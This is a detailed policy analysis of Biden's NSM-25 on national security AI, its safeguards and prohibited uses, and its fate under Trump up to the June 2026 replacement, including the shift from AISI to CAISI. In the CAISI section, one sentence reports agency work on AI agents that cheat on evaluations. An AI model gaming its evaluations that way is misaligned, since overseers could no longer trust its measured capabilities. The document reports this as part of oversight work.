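# Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI under the Trump administration

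## What the October 2024 memorandum ordered

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden signed on October 24, 2024, set out how US military, intelligence and other national security agencies should develop and use artificial intelligence. On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that NSM-25 came from, but he did not rescind the memorandum itself until June 5, 2026, when he signed its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

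NSM-25 grew out of Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), Biden's broad October 2023 order on AI. Section 4.8 gave White House staff 270 days to draft a national security memorandum for the president (Federal Register, 2023). The draft had to direct risk-management practices for national security uses of AI that might affect people's rights or safety, and continued action against adversaries' use of AI. In March 2024, the White House budget office issued separate rules for civilian agencies in memorandum M-24-10. NSM-25 covered the national security systems that those rules left out, meaning the government information systems used for intelligence, military and similar work.

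### Who it bound and who could cancel it

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The name changes with the president. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The Federation of American Scientists explains in *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights* that these documents do not appear in the Federal Register and that about half are classified. Biden published the October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, but kept an annex classified.

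The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concludes that a presidential directive, whatever its label, has the same legal force as an executive order and stays in effect after a change of administration until a president acts on it. By the same logic, a later president can cancel a directive without a vote in Congress. Congress can protect a directive's contents only by writing them into law.

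Biden addressed NSM-25 to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It bound those officials and their agencies but put no duties on AI companies. Its closing provisions rule out any right that a private person could enforce in court.

### Three objectives and the orders under them

Section 2 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to keep building an international framework for governing AI. The orders focus on "frontier" models, the general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance.

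NSM-25 made it a national security priority to help highly skilled noncitizens enter and work in the United States. Biden ordered the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal authority to bring in experts in AI and chip design. He gave the national security adviser 90 days to gather agencies to look for ways to speed up visas. He also ordered White House economists to study the market for AI talent and the competitive position of American AI companies.

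The memorandum required the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated computing facilities. The National Science Foundation was to keep distributing computing power and data to universities and others who lacked them, through a pilot called the National AI Research Resource. The White House chief of staff was to coordinate faster permitting for data centers, power lines and fiber. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out that the word "coordinate" was chosen carefully, because much of the authority over budgets and permits lies with Congress and with state and local governments.

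Section 3.2 dealt with foreign spying. Intelligence officials had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help identify threats to the American AI industry. They also had to list the weak points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could exploit them. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. The White House's summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), went further and said that NSM-25 made rivals' operations against the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority". The public text orders only the review, so any firmer instruction would have to be in the classified annex.

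Section 3.3 made the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary safety testing of frontier models. It also ordered other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, to build classified tests for cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological dangers.

Section 4 covered the agencies' own use of AI. Biden told them to revise their hiring policies and train their staff. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to set up a working group on buying AI, which would recommend changes to federal purchasing rules so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. Defense and the intelligence agencies also had to review their legal and privacy rules for AI, including for models trained on Americans' personal data. CSIS observes that agencies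 had struggled for years to reform in each of these areas.

Section 5 covered the international objective. Its main order gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for spreading norms of safe and rights-respecting AI, covering allies, competitors, the United Nations and the G7.

### The safeguards

Section 4.2(c) required agency heads to monitor, assess and mitigate nine kinds of risk from their own use of AI. Three are harms to the people affected: danger to life or property, harm to privacy, and unlawful discrimination or bias. "Inappropriate use" covers operators who don't understand a system's limits. "Lack of accountability" covers poor training or weak discipline, which can lead operators to trust a system too much or let misuse go without consequences. "Lack of transparency" covers gaps in agencies' records and the public's inability to see classified information. The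 technical risks are data spillage, in which a model reveals its training data or transfers classified material to the wrong network; poor performance; and deliberate manipulation by foreign states or other attackers.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024; "the Framework"), a companion document released the same day, set out how to manage these risks. It applied to intelligence agencies, and to other agencies outside the Executive Office of the President when they used AI as part of a national security system. Unlike most of NSM-25, it covered all kinds of AI. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council could update it without a new presidential memorandum.

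Section 4.2(e) fixed what the Framework had to contain:

- Each agency needed a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for its use of AI, and an AI Governance Board of senior officials.
- The Framework had to identify prohibited uses, and "high-impact" uses that called for minimum safeguards. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or democratic values.
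- Agencies had to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses and report it to the national security adviser.
- Privacy, civil liberties and safety officials had to have a place in oversight, and whistleblower protections had to cover problems with AI.
- Agencies had to train their staff and follow cybersecurity guidance for AI.
- Agencies had to create a waiver process for high-impact uses.

### What the Framework prohibited

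The Framework lists nine prohibited uses. An agency may not use AI with the "intent or purpose" to:

1. profile, target or track people's activities "based solely on" their exercise of rights under the Constitution and US law, including free expression, association and assembly;
2. unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to legal counsel;
3. unlawfully disadvantage a person over race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, disability status, sex, gender, gender identity or sexual orientation;
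4. detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state from data about that person, except for "a lawful and justified reason" such as supporting the health of consenting government personnel;
5. infer or determine, from biometric data alone, a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability status, gender identity or political identity;
6. estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike, including whether noncombatants are present, without both rigorous testing across the system's whole life and oversight by the trained personnel responsible for the estimates;
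7. make the final determination of a person's immigration classification, including asylum and other admission to the country;
8. produce and circulate reports or intelligence analysis that rest solely on AI output, without a warning clear enough for readers to recognize this;
9. "remove a human 'in the loop' for actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to "initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment".

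Two of the nine prohibitions are more like conditions. An agency may use AI to estimate civilian casualties if it tests and supervises the system, and it may circulate a report written entirely by AI if it labels the report. The nuclear rule also allows AI in the systems around a launch decision, as long as a human stays in the loop. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, renewed their commitment to that principle in Lima on November 16, 2024. A separate Defense Department directive, 3000.09, continued to govern autonomous weapons.

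### A high-impact use, step by step

The Framework presumes that AI is high-impact if it significantly influences whether an agency classifies someone as a suspected terrorist, where the label could affect that person's liberty, job or ability to enter the country. For example, if the Department of Homeland Security wants to use a model on a national security system to score travelers for links to terrorism, and officers will rely on the score when deciding whom to put on a watchlist, the department must complete the minimum practices before using the model.

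The department first writes an assessment of the model's purpose, expected benefit and possible failures, which should show that AI does the job better than the alternatives. It must also document where the data came from and whether they suit the task. If a vendor will not share the training data, the department must get an adequate description of them. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the department should not use the model. The department then tests the model in realistic conditions and, where practicable, has it evaluated by reviewers who had no direct part in building the system. The results go to the AI Governance Board. Staff check whether the model makes more errors for some demographic groups than others. Officers learn how it fails and how to avoid deferring to it, and a named chain of people is accountable for each decision.

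After launch the department keeps monitoring the model, reviews it periodically, and enters it in the annual inventory.

The department's Chief AI Officer may waive any of the minimum practices, but not the bans on prohibited uses, for up to a year, and may renew the waiver. The officer must first find in writing that compliance would endanger privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The public gets only a yearly count of waivers.

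The traveler has no guarantee of notice or appeal. The Framework provides for both, with qualifications, when AI informs an adverse employment decision about federal personnel. For everyone else, it only lists complaint procedures among the tasks oversight officials should consider.

### Early assessments

Specialists credited the administration for attempting this at all. In reactions that Just Security gathered, the law professor Ashley Deeks praised the attention to legality, testing and whistleblowers, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology official, found the Framework more promising than the memorandum. CSIS thought clear rules could speed adoption, because officials who know what is forbidden worry less about breaking rules by accident.

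The criticism centered on who would oversee the agencies. A July 2024 letter from civil society groups, published by the Brennan Center (2024), had called for regular reports to Congress and public disclosure of which systems the memorandum covered. Deeks noted that NSM-25 required no reports to Congress. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center wrote that outsiders could not tell which programs fell under the memorandum and which under the civilian rules. Patel and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union singled out the word "solely" in the first prohibition, since an agency can usually find a second reason to watch a person. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, objected that intelligence agencies would be judging their own waivers. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute had the opposite concern, that the restrictions might rule out uses whose value nobody could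 yet judge.

The objection about outside oversight is the strongest of these because the text supports it. The inventories, the reasons for waivers and the progress reports all go to officials inside the executive branch, and the public sees only the yearly totals and whatever else those officials choose to release.

### The calendar

Biden had 88 days left in office when he signed NSM-25. The memorandum set thirty tasks with deadlines counted from the date of signing, and only two of those deadlines fell before Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025.

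| Deadline | Date | Main work due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | November 23, 2024 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 days | December 8, 2024 | Coordination group of Chief AI Officers |
| 90 days | January 22, 2025 | Meeting on visas; review of intelligence priorities; committee on AI talent |
| 120 days | February 21, 2025 | International strategy; staff training plans; classified cyber and nuclear testing capability |
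| 150 days | March 23, 2025 | Cybersecurity guidance; study of joint development with allies |
| 180 days | April 22, 2025 | Ten tasks, including each department's own guidance on AI risk |
| 210 days | May 22, 2025 | Advice on purchasing rules; plan for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 240 days | June 21, 2025 | Support for biosafety and biosecurity tools |
| 270 days | July 21, 2025 | Agencies' first progress reports to the president |
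| 365 days | October 24, 2025 | Joint report on shared AI systems |
| 540 days | April 17, 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

The Framework set its own deadlines, counted from the same day. Agencies had until December 23, 2024 to appoint Chief AI Officers and set up governance boards, so Biden's officials were responsible for that work. The minimum practices for high-impact AI, which were the main safeguards, did not take effect until April 22, 2025, after Trump had taken office.

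Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) that the memorandum's success would depend on whether the next administration made it a priority. Before the election, CSIS noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal EO 14110, but it thought Trump might cancel only some provisions of NSM-25.

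## Whether the memorandum stayed in force after January 2025

Shortly before Trump took office in January 2025, Zach Shaw (2025) wrote *The National Security Memo on AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI that tried to predict what Trump would do with each main part of NSM-25. Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies. Shaw wrote that Trump could undo them by cancelling some or all of NSM-25 through a new memorandum or an executive order, or by informally telling agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it.

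Shaw thought Trump would cut the provisions on bias and discrimination first. Republicans had campaigned against such policies, and he could remove them without affecting the rest of the memorandum. The fate of the provisions on testing and risk management was harder to predict. NSM-25 imposed no duties on companies, and Trump's own AI orders of 2019 and 2020 had treated public trust as a way to encourage adoption. But some conservatives thought Biden had pursued safety mainly to prevent harm, and if the advocates of deregulation won that argument, Trump might rescind the whole memorandum.

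Shaw expected Trump to keep or expand the work on foreign threats through intelligence priorities, investment screening and supply chains, probably with China named outright. Even so, the White House might find it easier to repeal the whole document and replace the parts it needed. Shaw also expected more building of AI infrastructure without Biden's preference for clean power, and continued support for the National AI Research Resource, perhaps with less money. Efforts to recruit and train government AI staff seemed safe, but the provisions on skilled immigration seemed at risk because Trump's circle was split. Sriram Krishnan and Elon Musk favored visas for skilled workers, while Stephen Miller and Tom Homan had backed cuts in the first term.

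### Rescinded, carried over or lapsed

An order is *rescinded* when an official with the power to cancel it expressly does so. A task is *carried over* when it continues under a different document or body, whether or not the original order is still in force. A task has *lapsed* if nobody cancelled it but its deadline passed with no public sign that anyone had done it.

Whether NSM-25 was legally in force and whether agencies did the work it called for are separate questions. If Trump had used Shaw's informal route, the memorandum would have stayed legally in force while its tasks lapsed one after another. He could also rescind it and have the Pentagon continue the same work under a new order. The evidence is strong that NSM-25 stayed legally in force until June 5, 2026, but much less is known about how far agencies obeyed it.

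### Did it fall with EO 14110?

There is an argument that NSM-25 ended on Trump's first day because it depended on EO 14110, which he revoked that day. According to its opening sentence, the memorandum "fulfills the directive set forth in subsection 4.8" of that order. It uses the order's definitions and describes several of its own tasks as additions to tasks in the order. One provision directs a new committee on AI talent to send a representative to a task force that the order set up. NSM-25 also lacks the usual opening line invoking the president's constitutional authority, which, on this argument, leaves it no legal basis apart from EO 14110.

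Subsection 4.8 of EO 14110 only told White House staff to draft a memorandum and submit it. They had done so by October 2024, and Biden then signed it as president. Revoking the drafting instruction did not cancel the signed memorandum. The missing opening line does not change this, because form does not matter under the Justice Department's 2000 opinion. The opinion allows a directive to set its own end date, but NSM-25 set none and called for annual progress reports for at least five years. Revoking EO 14110 left some details unsettled, such as the seat on the task force, but a revoked order can still supply a definition.

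Trump's own orders also suggest that the memorandum stayed in force. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which he signed on January 20, revoked 78 listed actions, including EO 14110. Eleven were presidential memoranda, so the drafters could have included NSM-25, but it is not on the list. Three days later, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which told officials to review the policies, directives and other actions taken under EO 14110 and decide which to suspend, revise or rescind. That review would have been unnecessary if revoking EO 14110 had already ended them all. In June 2026, Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that it "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25. A president might rescind a memorandum that was no longer in force for the sake of tidiness, so this wording is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the earlier orders.

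EO 14148 revoked EO 14110 on January 20, and EO 14179 followed on January 23 with a review. Some summaries get this wrong. The OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026), an entry in the organization's database of AI policies, says that EO 14179 revoked EO 14110 "and all actions taken under it", and dates EO 14179 to January 20. The error is understandable because the introduction to EO 14179 says the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", although none of its operative sections revokes anything.

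### The reviews

Section 3 of EO 14148 required the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum issued since January 20, 2021, "for harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values". There were 25 of them, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a guide by a privacy advocacy group, and NSM-25 was the last. The adviser had 45 days, until March 6, 2025, to recommend which ones Trump should rescind. The same section required the heads of the White House's domestic policy and economic councils to review everything done under the revoked orders, which included EO 14110, and, by the same deadline, to send Trump a further list of Biden-era documents to cancel.

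The review under section 5 of EO 14179 had no deadline. Trump assigned it to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. They were to look for anything that might hinder American "global AI dominance", and agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind the "agency actions" identified. An agency head cannot cancel a president's memorandum, so the review could not have ended NSM-25 without Trump's signature, but it could lead agencies to change or rescind the rules they wrote to carry it out.

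Section 5 also required officials to grant "all available exemptions" from any policy they could not change immediately, until they could change it. Under the Framework, the obvious exemption was the Chief AI Officer's waiver. If the reviewers objected to the minimum safeguards, an agency could have waived many of them while still complying with NSM-25, provided the officer made the required findings. Whether any agency did so is unknown.

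Neither order required anyone to publish the results. As of October 22, 2025, EPIC listed eight national security memoranda from Trump's second term. None of the seven it described was about AI, and the eighth, NSPM-6, was secret. A secret memorandum could in theory have cancelled NSM-25, but then Trump would have had little reason to rescind it by name the following June.

People who followed the subject closely thought NSM-25 was still in force. In Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, an April 2025 podcast episode, host Brianna Rosen described it as "still in place". Her guest, Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, presumed that Trump's review covered it and was waiting for the outcome. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that NSM-25 "had governed AI in national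 security since 2024". Geltzer's view that the memorandum's fate was undecided carries the most weight, because he is a lawyer who had worked on such documents.

### The new civilian rules

The hardest legal question came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. EO 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, Biden's AI rules for civilian agencies. On April 3, 2025, ten days late, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

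NSM-25 made the Framework the national security counterpart of the civilian rules in M-24-10 "and any successor OMB policies", and required it to be as consistent with them as was feasible and appropriate. The Framework therefore had a new document to match from April 3, but its text did not change automatically, because any update had to go through the deputies' committee. NSM-25 also modeled the duties of Chief AI Officers on a subsection of M-24-10 without mentioning successors, which left agencies with a reference to a rescinded document.

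Vought's memorandum does not apply to AI used in a national security system. A footnote says other policies govern these systems, such as the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles, and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The footnote does not mention NSM-25 or the Framework, which were the most detailed rules on the subject and less than six months old.

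That omission was not a repeal. Vought introduced the list with "such as", so it was not meant to be complete, and a budget director cannot cancel a president's directive. But an official who relied on the footnote would not have learned that the Framework existed, which suggests that Vought's office was not eager to promote it.

The new rules share a key term with NSM-25. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), a summary of the changes, highlighted a single "high-impact AI" category. This was new for civilian agencies, since M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. But NSM-25 had already used the term "high-impact", so on this point Trump's civilian rules moved closer to Biden's national security rules. The definitions are similar, though the procedures around them differ more.

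| | NSM-25 and the Framework | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | A principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights, privacy, safety or democratic values | A principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to programs and services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets |
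| Safeguards due | April 22, 2025 | April 3, 2026 |
| Who hears of a waiver | Department head and national security adviser, within three days | OMB, within 30 days |
| What the public sees | Yearly count of waivers | Summary of each waiver and the reason for it, where law and policy allow |
| Appeals | Federal personnel, with qualifications | Anyone affected by a decision made with AI, "when appropriate" |

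If a Department of Homeland Security model that scores foreign travelers runs on an ordinary government system, M-25-21 presumes it is high-impact, because it helps assess the risk posed by foreigners seeking to enter the country. The traveler may get a human review and an appeal, and the public may learn why the department waived a safeguard. If the same model runs on a national security system, the traveler is guaranteed neither a review nor an appeal. M-25-21 is the more open of the two sets of rules, despite its emphasis on cutting bureaucracy. On the podcast, Geltzer also found a good deal of continuity with Biden in the new civilian rules, but less attention to equity and diversity.

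If NSM-25 had ceased to apply in January 2025, M-25-21 would not have replaced it, because Vought left out national security systems. He also exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum safeguards on all their systems, though he encouraged them to comply. The new rules do cover the Defense Department's ordinary systems, though the department does not have to inventory individual uses of AI. Rosen therefore overstated the exclusion in saying that the rules did not apply to the department at all.

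A companion memorandum on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), replaced Biden's M-24-18 and favored American products. It applies to contracts advertised from September 30, 2025. It too excludes national security systems, according to the OECD. It therefore did not affect NSM-25's separate working group on buying AI for defense and intelligence.

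### The AI Action Plan

EO 14179 also called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. The three offices that Trump had put in charge of the section 5 review produced the plan. In it, they celebrate the end of EO 14110 but do not mention NSM-25. Crossan, Franco and colleagues (2025) point out in *America's AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, that the plan consists of recommendations to the executive branch. The plan could neither rescind nor confirm NSM-25, but it does show which of the memorandum's tasks the new administration also wanted done.

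The clearest case is computing, where the plan goes beyond NSM-25's order to consider large-scale AI in new computing facilities and calls for technical standards for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. It also supports the National AI Research Resource and faster permits for data centers and power, but leaves out NSM-25's references to clean energy and climate goals.

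The plan aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, as NSM-25 did. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) highlighted the plan's proposal for a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems at the Defense Department. NSM-25 included no such facility. The plan also supports research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control, which NSM-25 had directed eight agencies to prioritize.

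On biosecurity, NSM-25 had ordered work on software that screens synthetic DNA orders for attempts to make something dangerous. Trump's plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. EO 14110, which Trump had revoked, contained a similar funding condition.

The plan keeps only part of NSM-25's approach to talent. It calls for the Defense Department to identify the AI skills its staff need and train them, and it proposes lending AI specialists between agencies. It leaves out NSM-25's effort to bring foreign experts into the country and has no equivalent of the memorandum's strategy for spreading rights-based norms abroad. Its international proposals aim to counter Chinese influence in global bodies, export American technology and, as Crossan and colleagues note, enforce export controls on advanced computing.

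### What agencies did with their orders

Deadlines in NSM-25 came due while the White House was writing its new policies. By April 22, 2025, the most important deadline for the safeguards, the heads of seven departments and the Director of National Intelligence had to issue or update their own guidance on AI risk in national security systems. NSM-25 required them to publish this guidance as far as was feasible and appropriate, but allowed them to add a classified annex.

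It is not clear whether the departments issued their guidance. Vought signed M-25-21 nineteen days before the guidance was due, so its absence from his footnote is not evidence that it was never issued. EPIC's guide, from six months after the deadline, describes what NSM-25 required and mentions no department's guidance. In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded NSM-25 together with its "associated guidance". That phrase must include the Framework, but it does not show whether any department had written its own rules. This evidence is not enough to conclude that the task lapsed, since a department could have published its guidance without attracting notice or kept it classified.

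The agencies' progress reports, due in July 2025, and the joint report on shared AI systems, due in October, are even harder to trace. NSM-25 did not require anyone to publish them, so the agencies might have complied fully without leaving a public record.

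## The AI Safety Institute as industry's point of contact

Most of NSM-25's tasks produced documents that agencies did not have to publish. Testing frontier models involved private companies, so that part of the memorandum left more public evidence.

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST after EO 14110, and by October 2024 AISI had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the agreements built on the order and on AI companies' voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Section 3.3(c) of NSM-25 then made AISI the "primary United States Government point of contact" with private developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's public release.

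### What the role included

Under the memorandum, AISI was to lead the government's unclassified testing of AI models before their release. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without human direction. Where appropriate, they also had to address risks to human and civil rights, such as discrimination and threats to privacy or free expression.

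AISI could test a model only if the company agreed. It would check whether the model could help with hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. Before the model's release, AISI would send its findings and any suggested fixes to the national security adviser, other agencies and the developer. The developer did not have to act on them, and section 3.3 did not allow AISI to demand a model, delay a release or penalize a company. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was the main channel for telling the developer.

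Section 3.3(d) limited AISI's role in two ways. Other agencies could still run their own tests on models they were considering buying, and AISI had no say over whether a model was fit for the government's national security work. An intelligence agency that wanted to use a commercial model for analysis had to evaluate it under the Framework, even if AISI had already tested the same model for its usefulness to weapon makers.

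The memorandum gave the most sensitive testing to agencies that already held the relevant secrets:

- The Energy Department led all testing for nuclear and radiological risk. It had to build facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, and to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more dangerous.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), working with AISI, had to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could assist offensive cyber operations.
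- For chemical and biological threats, AISI handled unclassified tests, and joined the Energy and Homeland Security departments in planning classified ones.

Every agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. This was supposed to bring the government's knowledge of frontier models together at AISI.

### What became of AISI's deadlines

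AISI had four tasks with deadlines. The first was to "pursue" testing of at least two frontier models before their release. According to NIST's list of its releases, AISI worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the two published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. Anthropic had released its model two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so AISI did that pre-release testing before it had the order. Only the o1 test counts if testing had to follow the signing. But the order required AISI only to pursue testing, subject to companies' cooperation, so it is fair to call the task done.

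The second task was guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse and testing whether safeguards work. AISI issued a second public draft of its guidelines in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, and NIST's list includes no final version. The institute's successor has since worked on related subjects. One of its drafts, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon, and measuring it was the first topic on NSM-25's list. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI since September 2026.)

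AISI also had to develop or recommend benchmarks or other ways of assessing models in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. There is no public sign that it did so by the deadline. Later papers, including one on the statistics of evaluating language models, deal with parts of the problem. In July 2026, NIST launched a service that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The service is close to what NSM-25 required, but it came more than a year late.

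The fourth task was to report to the president each year on AISI's findings, whether developers needed to fix anything, and how good the tests were. No such report is public, though NSM-25 did not require publication.

| AISI's task | Due | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue pre-release tests of two frontier models | April 22, 2025 | Joint US-UK evaluations published in November and December 2024 | Done |
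| Issue guidance for developers | April 22, 2025 | Draft guidelines in January 2025; drafts on related subjects in 2026 | Carried over |
| Develop or recommend benchmarks or other methods | April 22, 2025 | Papers on methods; NIST platform in July 2026 | Carried over |
| Report to the president | July 21, 2025, then yearly | None | Lapsed |

### Lutnick's new instructions

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The wording resembles NSM-25's, but Lutnick did not mention the memorandum. He also kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the unclassified tests for cyber, biological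 and chemical dangers.

Lutnick dropped two subjects when he told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". He did not name system autonomy among those risks, and he did not mention civil rights, privacy or discrimination at all. His statement also does not explicitly mention testing before release, which had been the center of AISI's role.

He also gave CAISI tasks that NSM-25 had not given AISI. CAISI was to compare American and adversary AI systems, track the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors and hidden foreign influence in adversaries' models. It was also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

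NSM-25 was still in force, so Commerce still had to build a lasting capacity to test for autonomy. This is compatible with Lutnick's list of risks, which he introduced with "such as" and so did not present as complete. The two documents are harder to reconcile on civil rights, which testers were to address "as appropriate" under the memorandum. The department could have argued that it never found such tests appropriate, but there is no sign that anyone asked it to explain.

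Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was a misleading description of AISI, which could not regulate anyone.

### A new name or a new purpose?

Some observers thought little had changed except the name. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed CAISI's attention to security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating AI had begun in Trump's first term. Almost a year later, Tom's Hardware wrote that the institute's core function was largely the same despite the rhetoric.

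CAISI's dealings with American companies support that view. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, which is much of what section 3.3(c) had ordered. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CIO Dive reported that the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, and that the terms now reflected directives from Lutnick and the Action Plan. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model can do, including what it would normally refuse. With the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships, CAISI had agreements with five leading developers, up from two under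 Biden.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements did change the administration's tone, but testing under voluntary agreements began during the Biden administration, and CAISI had never stopped it.

The argument that CAISI's purpose changed rests on its assigned priorities and its publications. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment to favor American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities could fit under secure deployment, but it was no longer a separate focus area.

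Most of the evaluations NIST has listed since the renaming are of Chinese models. CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, and later two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, credited CAISI with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and with exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Under NSM-25, the tests AISI published were of American models about to be publicly released.

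CAISI also signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations for USAi, a federal AI platform. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the Action Plan's recommendation that NIST, including CAISI, work with industry to include AI in standards and plans for responding to incidents.

Both readings are partly right, but the change of purpose matters more to people outside the government. CAISI kept AISI's access to American models and extended it to more companies, but it published less about those models and more about their Chinese rivals. Its work no longer covers civil rights, and NIST's summaries of its releases do not mention discrimination. In practice, CAISI has partly returned to the subject of autonomy, since recent releases cover AI agents that cheat on evaluations and how to handle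 incidents during training and testing.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, three days before he rescinded NSM-25. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives three officials 60 days to set up a new system for testing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They are the treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary acting through NIST's director, but the order does not name CAISI.

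The system has two parts. A classified benchmarking process measures models' cyber abilities and sets a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development crosses that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public gets the model.

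EO 14409 gives the NSA the central role and Commerce an advisory one. Three departments share the lead, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War. Commerce is not among those consulted on that decision. NSM-25 had also assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA, but in coordination with AISI and as a complement to AISI's unclassified work.

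The order is narrower than section 3.3 in that it covers cyber capabilities but does not set up testing for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers. It is no more compulsory than section 3.3, since its section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought that assessments under the order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

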